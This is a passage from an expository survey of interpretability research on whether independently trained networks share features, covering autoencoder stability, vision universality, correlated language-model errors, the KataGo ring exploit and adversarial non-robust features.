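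Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seed. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding the activations. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single feature in the other autoencoder. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

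Some of the features that appeared in only one run were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned counterpart in the other run responded to fragments of words. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

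These autoencoders were all trained on the same network, so the network can't explain their differences. If someone trained one autoencoder on each of two identical networks, more than half of the features found in one network might seem to be missing from the other. Failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ, unless we know how often the tool finds the same feature twice in one network. Mahner and colleagues' figure of 0.84 provides this baseline for their method.

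Agreement depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agreed less and that longer training increased agreement. An older type, which penalises the total strength of the active features, agreed more than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies with smaller autoencoders of the older type had reported that runs shared more than 90% of their features.

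Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. The average rate was about 75% under a less strict matching rule, which compared only the directions used to rebuild activations. Most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none, and the first group was larger. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

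The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose, for example, that one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so a comparison of single features would find no agreement. But both sets can rebuild any activation in this three-dimensional space, so comparing the spaces they cover would show complete agreement.

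Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from several runs, removed duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialize a new autoencoder. After further training, this autoencoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. So researchers could first find the features that recur across extractions from one network, then look for only those in other networks.

### Training one autoencoder on several networks

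Researchers can train an autoencoder on several networks together, so that they don't have to match features afterwards. Thasarathan and colleagues, whom Mahner and colleagues cite, used this method to find directions that a small set of models shares. In a typical design, each network has its own direction for each feature, but all the networks share one list of feature strengths. The autoencoder calculates these strengths from one network's activations and uses them to rebuild every network's activations for the same input. If feature 12 responds to dogs, for example, it has a direction in each network.

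Joint training rewards features that are useful for several networks at once, so the autoencoder may merge two similar concepts into one, or neglect a concept that only one network has. Being on the shared list is therefore not enough to show agreement. One check is to calculate feature 12 from network A alone and from network B alone, and see whether it responds to the same inputs. Another is to see how much worse the autoencoder rebuilds each network's activations without that feature. The result could still depend on the seed, so it is also worth repeating the joint training with different seeds.

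### Same algorithm, different features

Even a perfect extraction method would not settle how closely two features must match to count as agreeing. Networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, illustrate the problem. On a clock with five hours numbered 0 to 4, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a small network adding on a 113-hour clock places the numbers on circles and adds their angles.

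On a clock with p hours, the network gives the number a the angle θa, where θ = 2πq/p and q is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs:

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

A similar formula gives the sine. The score for each possible answer c is cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. When p is a prime number, such as 5 or 113, any frequency from 1 to p − 1 works, and networks with different random starting points learn different frequencies.

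Suppose p is 5, and network A uses frequency 1 while network B uses frequency 2. The numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 in network A and 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 in network B. The two nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 4 in network A, and 2 and 3 in network B. Every other number also has entirely different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so the two-neighbour overlap is 0. CKA is also exactly 0, even though both networks use the same algorithm and always give the right answer.

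Real networks use several frequencies at once, five for the 113-hour clock, so two networks may share some of them. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of variation in the networks that learned to combine shuffles. By contrast, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, describes networks that also place numbers on circles but use a different procedure to compute the answer from them.

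Whether networks A and B agree depends on how one describes the concept. "The angle at frequency 1" occurs only in network A, while "position on a circle" occurs in both. A more general description makes a match easier to find but less informative. If the description is only "the sum of the two numbers", any two accurate networks will match, and the match gives no evidence that they work the same way.

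## Are the features that networks share the ones that people understand?

To answer this question, researchers need to measure both how widely networks share each feature and whether that feature makes sense to people. Mahner and colleagues did both for vision. They calculated universality scores for the 8,100 features of their 162 models and asked people what the features had picked out.

### What people saw

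The 22,248 photographs show 1,854 kinds of everyday object, with 12 photographs of each. The features came from the next-to-last layer of each model. Many features were near-duplicates, so the researchers sorted them into 1,059 clusters and took the most typical feature from each.

For each of these 1,059 features, crowd workers looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on it, with at most one photograph per kind of object. They chose "semantic" if the photographs shared a type of object or an idea, "visual" if they shared a look, such as a colour or texture, "both", or "neither". The researchers kept the answers of the 432 participants, out of 570, who passed an attention check. Here are four of the features, with descriptions based on what language models wrote about the same photographs:

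| Photographs | Majority label | Votes for it | Universality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared food, close up | Semantic | 8 of 9 | 0.30 |
| Round, dial-like objects, many of them metallic | Visual | 8 of 11 | 0.15 |
| Plants and flowers, mostly green | Both | 10 of 10 | 0.29 |
| Unrelated animals, tools, people and food | Neither | 10 of 10 | 0.01 |

The full results follow the same pattern. The label "neither" was given to 78% of the least shared features and 4% of the most shared. Features labeled "semantic" or "both" made up 80% of the most shared. Purely visual features were about equally common at every level of universality.

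Raters agreed only moderately. The typical rater chose the majority label 67% of the time. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves reached the same label 57% of the time for a typical feature. Agreement between the halves was highest for "neither", at 77%, and lowest for "both", at 35%. So the raters agreed fairly well on which features had no pattern, but less on what kind of pattern the others had.

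Two checks that did not use the raters gave similar results. In the most universal tenth of features, differences between kinds of object accounted for 78% of the variation in scores, so photographs of the same kind of object tended to score alike. The figure for the least universal tenth was 29%. Mahner and colleagues also tried to predict each feature from the meanings of the objects' names, as represented by a language model. Features that were easier to predict this way tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62. The corresponding correlation for simple image statistics, such as brightness and edges, was zero.

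The raters' willingness to answer "neither" is also reassuring. Annotators in the BERT study found patterns even along most random directions, whereas the raters here rejected most of the unshared features. But the rule of one photograph per kind of object may have made some very specific features look meaningless. The grid for a feature that responds only to guitars would contain one guitar and 63 photographs that barely activate the feature.

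### Predicting the odd one out

Mahner and colleagues also compared the features with about 4.6 million human judgments of similarity. For each judgment, a person saw three objects and chose the one least like the other two. To get a model's answer, the researchers found the two objects with the most similar feature scores and took the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

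Models with more universal features predicted people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 models. The researchers also divided each model's 50 features into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half matched people's choices 42% of the time, the less universal half 37%, and all 50 features together about 44%. The more universal half alone therefore achieved roughly four-fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing.

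Some of the correlation arises because universal features tend to follow object categories, as people's judgments do. When Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how closely each model's features followed these categories, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 79 untrained network designs with random weights. These networks agreed with one another about as much as the trained models did, with average universality scores of 0.22 and 0.20 respectively, but they hardly agreed with the trained models. Their universality still had a correlation of 0.67 with success at predicting people's choices, although their average accuracy was only 35%. The comparison between the two halves of a model's features is therefore better evidence that people and trained networks share something, even though the halves differ by only five percentage points.

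Experiments that change the networks also provide some evidence. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgments of similarity. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average went from 0.20 to 0.26. So making a network more like people usually made it more like other networks. This does not establish that whatever networks share will make sense to people.

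### How far the result reaches

"Most shared" is a relative term here, since even the highest universality score was only 0.54.

The extraction method may also explain part of the link between sharing and interpretability. For some features, agreement between repeated extractions from the same network was as low as 0.23. A feature that the method can't recover reliably from one network is unlikely to score highly across many, and it may look meaningless because it is an arbitrary mixture of other features. To rule this out, researchers could compare shared and unshared features that are equally repeatable within their own networks.

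A more basic limit is that people shaped both the models and the images. At least 64 of the models learned to sort photographs into the same 1,000 categories, which people chose and named. If many networks have a food feature, this may be partly because people trained them to tell foods apart. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks people find useful, and that their images show everyday objects.

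Networks trained on other tasks or images shared less with the rest. The study included 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, such as estimating depth or removing noise from an image. Their group averages for universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. Among them, object classification gave the highest universality and noise removal the lowest. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.06, while one with the same design trained on varied objects scored 0.11. If most of the 162 models had been trained to remove noise or recognise faces, different features might have scored as universal, and people might have found them harder to label.

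### Universal dimensions and the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They measured a component's universality by how well a weighted combination of another network's activations could predict it, taking the median over all the other networks. This standard is looser than one-to-one matching because the other network doesn't need a single feature that matches the component.

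They measured similarity to the brain in the same way, by predicting each component from brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. Most components scored close to zero on both measures, but a few scored high on both. The table shows the correlation between universality and brain similarity in four sets of networks. The last column adjusts for each component's rank, because components that vary a lot tend to be easier to predict from anything.

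| Networks compared | Components | Correlation | After adjusting for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random starting points | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different designs | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 without training | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The untrained networks have the highest correlation, but their shared components resembled brain activity much less than those of trained networks did. For the 100 most universal components in a late layer of networks trained on different tasks, Chen and Bonner found a correlation of 0.37 between how similar photographs were on those components and how similar their captions were in meaning. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal components. It was 0.05 for the untrained networks' 100 most universal components, which mainly captured broad patterns of light and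 dark.

Most of the nine training tasks, such as working out how far an image had been rotated, did not use category names. So human labels are probably not the only reason that networks share meaningful features. However, all nine networks learned from the same kind of photographs. In a preliminary comparison by Chen and Bonner, networks trained on faces, places or objects also shared some components. The two studies of universality are not fully independent, since Michael Bonner worked on both.

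A match with brain scans is weaker evidence of understanding than the raters' labels. It shows that the visual system carries some of the same information, but a person may not be able to use that information to sort new examples.

### Images that only one network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested what information networks discard. They created model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at one stage of a network's processing. To make each one, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the activations nearly matched. The network classifies a metamer of a dog photograph as a dog, so if people can't see a dog in it, the network has discarded something that people need.

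People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early stages, which look much like the original photographs. On metamers from the last stages of standard networks, they did little better than guessing, and many of those images looked like noise. The first five networks tested included the two that then ranked highest for predicting brain responses. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a model predicted brain responses and how recognisable its metamers were. So a network can predict brain responses well and still be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people.

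Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of those networks also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. People's success at recognising metamers correlated strongly with other networks' success, both across 219 stages of vision models and across 144 stages of speech models. They conclude that the mismatch with people comes largely from quirks of the individual network.

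Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because early-stage metamers are almost copies of the photograph and so are easy to recognise. Comparing metamers from the same stage is more informative. Some networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. People and other networks recognised late-stage metamers from these networks better than those from standard networks, although people still found them harder to recognise than natural photographs.

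This suggests that other networks can help predict what people will recognise, at least for familiar objects and words. But a metamer tests a whole stage of a network at once, so the experiment can't show which individual features people share.

### Language models

The closest evidence on language models compares repeated extractions from one network (see the previous section) rather than separately trained networks. It can show whether features that an extraction method finds reliably are easier to interpret.

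Paulo and Belrose tested interpretability automatically. A language model describes a feature, and a language model then uses that description to judge which of 200 passages activate it (half do). This is in effect a teaching test in which the student is a language model and learns from a description instead of examples. The average score was 0.72, and features that appeared in more extractions tended to score higher.

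But many features that appeared only once also scored well. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description scored 0.91. Its closest counterpart in another extraction responded to punctuation and short linking words. Keeping only the features that recur would therefore discard some that are easy to describe.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a clearer split across 96 extractions from GPT-2. They counted 4.5 times as many perfect interpretability scores among the features that almost always recurred as among those that almost never did. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

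As in vision, the recurring features had more to do with meaning and the others with surface form. But the recurring features were active at 0.44% of word positions, compared with 0.18% for the others. A common feature gives both the extraction method and the describing model more examples to learn from, so frequency could explain some of the link. People did not judge these features. Applying a written description to 200 passages shows that the description works, but does not test whether anyone could learn the feature from examples.

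### Are shared features more important to the network?

If the features that matter most to a network were also the ones that networks share and people understand, studying shared features would explain most of what the network does. An earlier result seemed promising. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, looked at interactions, which are effects that parts of an input have only in combination. In "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the interaction between the two words is

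I = v(both) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

where v is the network's output score when only the words in brackets, out of these two, are visible. If the scores are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 1.5. The pair adds far more than the two words do separately.

Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks on the same task and checked whether strong interactions in one were also strong in the other. The share found in both rose from about 50% to as much as 95% as they restricted the comparison to stronger interactions in the first. For random sets of interactions, the share was usually below 5%. They took this as evidence that the interactions represent meaningful knowledge, but did not test whether people could understand or learn them.

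Mahner and colleagues found no such link between a feature's strength and how widely models share it. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones explained the model's similarities between photographs. This loss had a correlation with universality of 0.01 across all features, and typically 0.08 within a model, so features specific to a few models contributed about as much as widely shared ones. Studying only the shared features would give an account of the network that makes sense but leaves out much of how it arranges objects.

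Chen and Bonner, in contrast, found that shared components tended to be the ones with the most variation. When they kept only the five or ten most universal components of each trained network, its overall similarity to the brain hardly fell, and on average rose slightly. The methods probably explain much of this disagreement. Principal components include many directions in which a network's activity barely varies, and the shared ones look important by comparison. Mahner and colleagues' method keeps only 50 features per model, which excludes most minor ones. Neither study measured how much the network's own decisions depend on shared features.

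### Choosing what to teach

For everyday vision, agreement between networks is a useful way to choose which features to study with people. Going by Mahner and colleagues' labels, about 96 of 100 features from the most shared group would show a visible pattern, compared with about 22 of 100 from the least shared group. Researchers who studied only the most shared features would miss those 22, some of which may matter to how the network works.

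The chosen features would still need a teaching test. The raters never had to say what the pattern was or find it in a new photograph, so two people could both answer "semantic" while thinking of different concepts. Because Mahner and colleagues published the feature scores for every photograph, others could show people high-scoring and low-scoring photographs and then ask them to sort new ones. Comparing the results for shared and unshared features would show whether the shared ones are also easier to learn.

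The labels are much weaker evidence about concepts that people lack. Each rater judged 18 grids in about six minutes, or 20 seconds per grid, which is enough to recognise a familiar concept but rarely enough to learn a new one. Even eye specialists would probably have labelled a grid of male retinas "neither", because they could not tell male eyes from female ones before their 15-minute lesson. The label "neither" therefore covers both noise and concepts that people could learn if taught. The 4% of highly shared features with that label may be the most interesting ones to teach, although some may have been mislabelled.

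The studies of shared features described here used everyday photographs, speech, ordinary text and simple classification tasks, so they don't show whether the link between agreement and understanding holds where networks have learned things that people don't know. Chess would be a better place to test whether agreement between networks predicts which new concepts people can learn. Researchers could extract concepts from several independently trained chess networks, choose some that recur and some that do not, and teach both kinds to strong players without telling them which is which.

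## Can networks agree on an artifact, or on something people cannot grasp?

Both can happen. Many networks that learn separately still train on the same photographs or web pages, with similar designs and the same training goal, and any of these can lead them all to the same mistake. Networks can also all learn something that helps with their task but that people don't notice. How much their agreement proves depends on what else could have caused it. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 1960s, mostly about scientific models, which often agree with one another although none is exactly true.

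### When agreement is evidence

A mathematical model of a population leaves out most of the biology, so its results may come from the simplifications. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposes treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption. Levins calls a result that all the models give a robust theorem, and describes truth reached this way as "the intersection of independent lies". For example, three models of evolution in an uncertain environment treat habitats and genes differently, but all predict that species will evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Philosophers call the method robustness analysis.

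Levins also describes two models that agree for a bad reason. One is a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when it is small, and K is the size that the environment can support. When K fluctuates, the equation implies that a higher r makes the average population smaller. A more complex model with many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, and nobody intended r to mean that. The result can reverse if outside predators remove a share p of the population. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 100 and p is 0.5, it settles at 50 when r is 1 and at 75 when r is 2.

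Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that robustness analysis tries to confirm a result without evidence from the world. If one of the models is known to be true, anything they all imply must be true. But if they may all be false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that the method identifies robust theorems, which link a shared assumption to a result, and that these can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence.

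Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts idealised models with bathroom scales. Suppose you step on several scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds. Any of them could be faulty, but different faults would be very unlikely to give the same reading. Your weight is a much better explanation, because it causes the readings. Harris argues that idealised models are different, since the truth of a conclusion does not cause the models to reach it.

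Trained networks are closer to scales than to Levins's models. Their features come from data, which come from the world, so a real pattern can cause many networks to develop a matching feature. This partly answers Orzack and Sober's objection. But as Harris points out, the argument about the scales works only if they have no fault in common. Networks trained on the same data could share a fault, just as scales from the same factory could.

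### What three networks are worth

Suppose a candidate feature is equally likely to be real or an artifact. A network has an 80% chance of developing it if it is real and a 20% chance if it is an artifact. If n independent networks all have the feature, then

P(real) = 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ)

This gives 80% for one network and 98.5% for three. But if a single cause determines whether all three networks have the feature, the second and third provide no further evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

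Researchers usually don't know which of these situations they are in. If there is a one-half chance that all the networks share a single cause, the probability that the feature is real becomes

P(real) = (0.8 + 0.8ⁿ) / (0.8 + 0.8ⁿ + 0.2 + 0.2ⁿ)

| Networks that all have the feature | Independent | Single shared cause | One-half chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% | 86% |
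| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80% | 82% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 80% | 80% |

In the last column, adding networks beyond the third weakens the evidence. Ten independent networks would all have a real feature only 11% of the time, so if all ten do have it, the probability of a shared cause rises from 50% to 90%. Ten networks with a shared cause provide only as much evidence as one network.

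The example assumes that the networks share either one cause or none. Under that assumption, agreement among nine networks out of ten is better evidence than agreement among all ten. A single shared cause can't produce a split, so the networks must be independent, and the probability that the feature is real is 99.998%. In practice, nine networks might have trained on one collection of images and the tenth on another. The split would then show that the feature depends on the collection.

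Networks can also agree on an artifact when no training run influences another. The example assumes that artifacts are rare, but if every network trains on X-rays with the same hospital's stamp, each may have an 80% chance of learning to detect the stamp. The artifact is then as likely to recur as a real feature, so the probability that a shared feature is real stays at 50%, however many networks agree.

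Climate scientists have a similar problem with their models. According to Parker's *Climate Science* (2024), the few dozen leading models come from a common approach and their errors about past climates are correlated, so the effective number of independent models may be only about a dozen. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker examined several arguments for trusting a prediction because today's models agree on it. None of them showed that such a prediction is likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it.

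Others are more optimistic. As Parker reports, the philosopher Corey Dethier thinks it reasonable to assume that climate models are reliable on yes/no questions unless specific evidence suggests otherwise, because they rest on accepted physics and scientists test them extensively. Eric Winsberg thinks that agreement supports a hypothesis when it helps rule out enough alternatives. Parker adds that near-unanimity on many questions of the same type is itself informative. Models that were right about half the time would often disagree, so models that almost always agree are probably either very reliable or very unreliable. Determining which requires other knowledge. Physics provides some of it for climate models, but researchers who compare networks rarely have an equally good theory of which features a network should contain.

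Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses exclude one another. This is a problem for interpretability too. If many vision models have a feature that responds to close-up photographs of food, their agreement supports both "food" and "close-up" and can't show which one the feature represents.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

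Comparing networks' errors is one way to find out how independent they are. When two models give the same wrong answer, they must agree for some reason other than the answer being right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

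Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Shared training may not fully explain the agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose two models independently choose the most plausible of three wrong answers 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. They will agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the figure on the first leaderboard. Treating agreement as a sign of truth is equally risky whether the cause is in the models or in the questions.

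Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert correlated errors into an effective number of independent models. They studied language models acting as judges, which choose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. Its correlation was 0.206, which made it equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and was equivalent to only 1.4, although each model was right 91–93% of the time. The 0.56 is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because these models made few errors on the 400 pairs of answers in the test. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9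 independent judges to 3.8.

Unanimous panels can also be wrong surprisingly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

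A high correlation between models' errors does not always mean that the models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. It measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who knew nothing and guessed independently could get a similar figure. If the events happen half the time, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If the guesses have a standard deviation of 0.25, and so a variance of 0.0625, the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8, because the same outcomes are subtracted from both forecasters' guesses.

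The testing procedure can also create shared patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, which might reveal missing knowledge. Within a single model, such groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or example prompt, but Ali found no sign of them when drawing the answers independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern after overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern followed the letters instead of the questions when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mostly on one small model.

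All of these studies compare answers, so they can show that models are not independent but not which internal features they have in common.

### Similar representations of problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of 16 language models on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common misconceptions and everyday situations. In the main group of 14 models, representations were more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved, the opposite of what one might expect if representations converge because models capture reality better. Average similarity, measured by CKA, fell from 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved to 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Overlap between nearest neighbours fell from 0.645 to 0.584. Adding two much larger models hardly changed the gap in CKA.

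The gap depended on the subject, though:

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The average of these four differences is 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled. Part of the pooled gap may come from the mix of subjects in each group, because CKA is sensitive to large differences between types of input. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

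The models' designs can also make them similar. Untrained versions of the models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864, so models can score that high without learning anything. The trained models averaged 0.612, and Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less so. That conclusion is less safe, because 0.612 is far below the 0.83 to 0.90 that the trained models scored in the other comparison, and the main text does not explain why. Mahner and colleagues' untrained vision networks agreed with one another about as much as the trained ones did.

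Usama and Chang also checked whether the models use what they share. They trained a decoder to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to the other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the decoder relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a test on more problems, so the models made little use of the weak signal they shared.

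### A blind spot that people learned to exploit

Go is a clear case of a shared mistake that people could understand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played badly by ordinary standards.

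In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The opponent's most successful method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One possible explanation is that the network counts a group's empty points by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same points more than once.

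The method also won a few percent of games against two separately trained programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) later tested several defences, including a different type of network. Newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the same attack. So the weakness extends beyond one training run or design. These programs all learned mainly by playing against themselves, and such games may contain too few dangerous rings to correct the mistake.

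People learned the method by studying the opponent's games. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. To do this, the player had to predict which positions the program would misjudge, a task much like the learner's in a teaching test.

Suppose researchers extracted a feature for "this group is safe" from each program. It would probably match well across the programs, even on many of the rings that they misjudge. People could also learn when the feature is active, including in positions where it is wrong. The feature might pass both an agreement test and a teaching test even though it is wrong about some positions. In Go, anyone can expose the mistake by playing on until the stones are captured, but few other subjects have such a clear way to check.

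### Patterns in images that people overlook

Networks can also share useful information that people don't perceive. The best-known example comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many of these changes affect patterns that do help classify images.

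In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after the worst possible small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not after such changes.

People could miss a pattern that a network could use. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, ranging from 0 for black to 1 for white. Photographs of dogs contain a faint texture that shifts every pixel by 0.005 in a fixed pattern of lighter and darker points, and photographs of cats contain the reverse. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.25, so people can't see the texture. A network can average all the pixels after flipping the sign of those the dog texture darkens, which reduces the random variation to 0.25/√10,000,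 or 0.0025. The 0.005 shift is then twice as large as the random variation, and the network can tell dogs from cats about 98% of the time. Changing each pixel by 0.01 is enough to turn the dog texture into the cat texture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with training pictures that looked mislabelled to people. They altered photographs slightly so that a network put them in the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that people saw as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from ten classes. It was right about 63% of the time when they had chosen the wrong labels at random. In a stricter version, they always changed each label to the next class on a list, so anyone who learned from the visible objects would answer wrongly in the test. The new network was still right about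 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The small changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs, and the new network must have learned them. Separately trained networks pick up similar non-robust features, which can explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. In an agreement test, such features might look just as universal as ears or fur.

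Later work limited the claim in two ways. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran created altered images that fooled one network but not others, and that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples exploit the errors of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested non-robust features with other training goals, such as filling in missing parts of an image. The features were much less useful to these networks than to networks that learned from labels. Li and colleagues concluded that the features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of training.

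This result also shows that an agreement test should vary the networks' training goal, not just their design. Twenty classifiers with different designs might share a non-robust feature because they all learned from labels. Adding another twenty would not reveal this, but adding a few networks with a different training goal might.

People may be able to perceive these patterns to some degree. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered images and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when neither looked anything like one. But a small bias in a forced choice is much weaker evidence of understanding than the ability to classify new images.

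People can also understand a pattern that they cannot see. Anyone can understand the faint dog texture from the description above, and a simple program could make it visible. For a real network, though, researchers may have no such description and know only that a set of small changes moves the network's answer from "dog" to "cat".

### A word that shortens answers

Language models can share associations that seem strange to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma, a small open model from Google. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the word inside the model, until requests that used the word to describe the desired answer produced a single sentence. When they asked for synonyms of the word, Gemma suggested "lack", among others.

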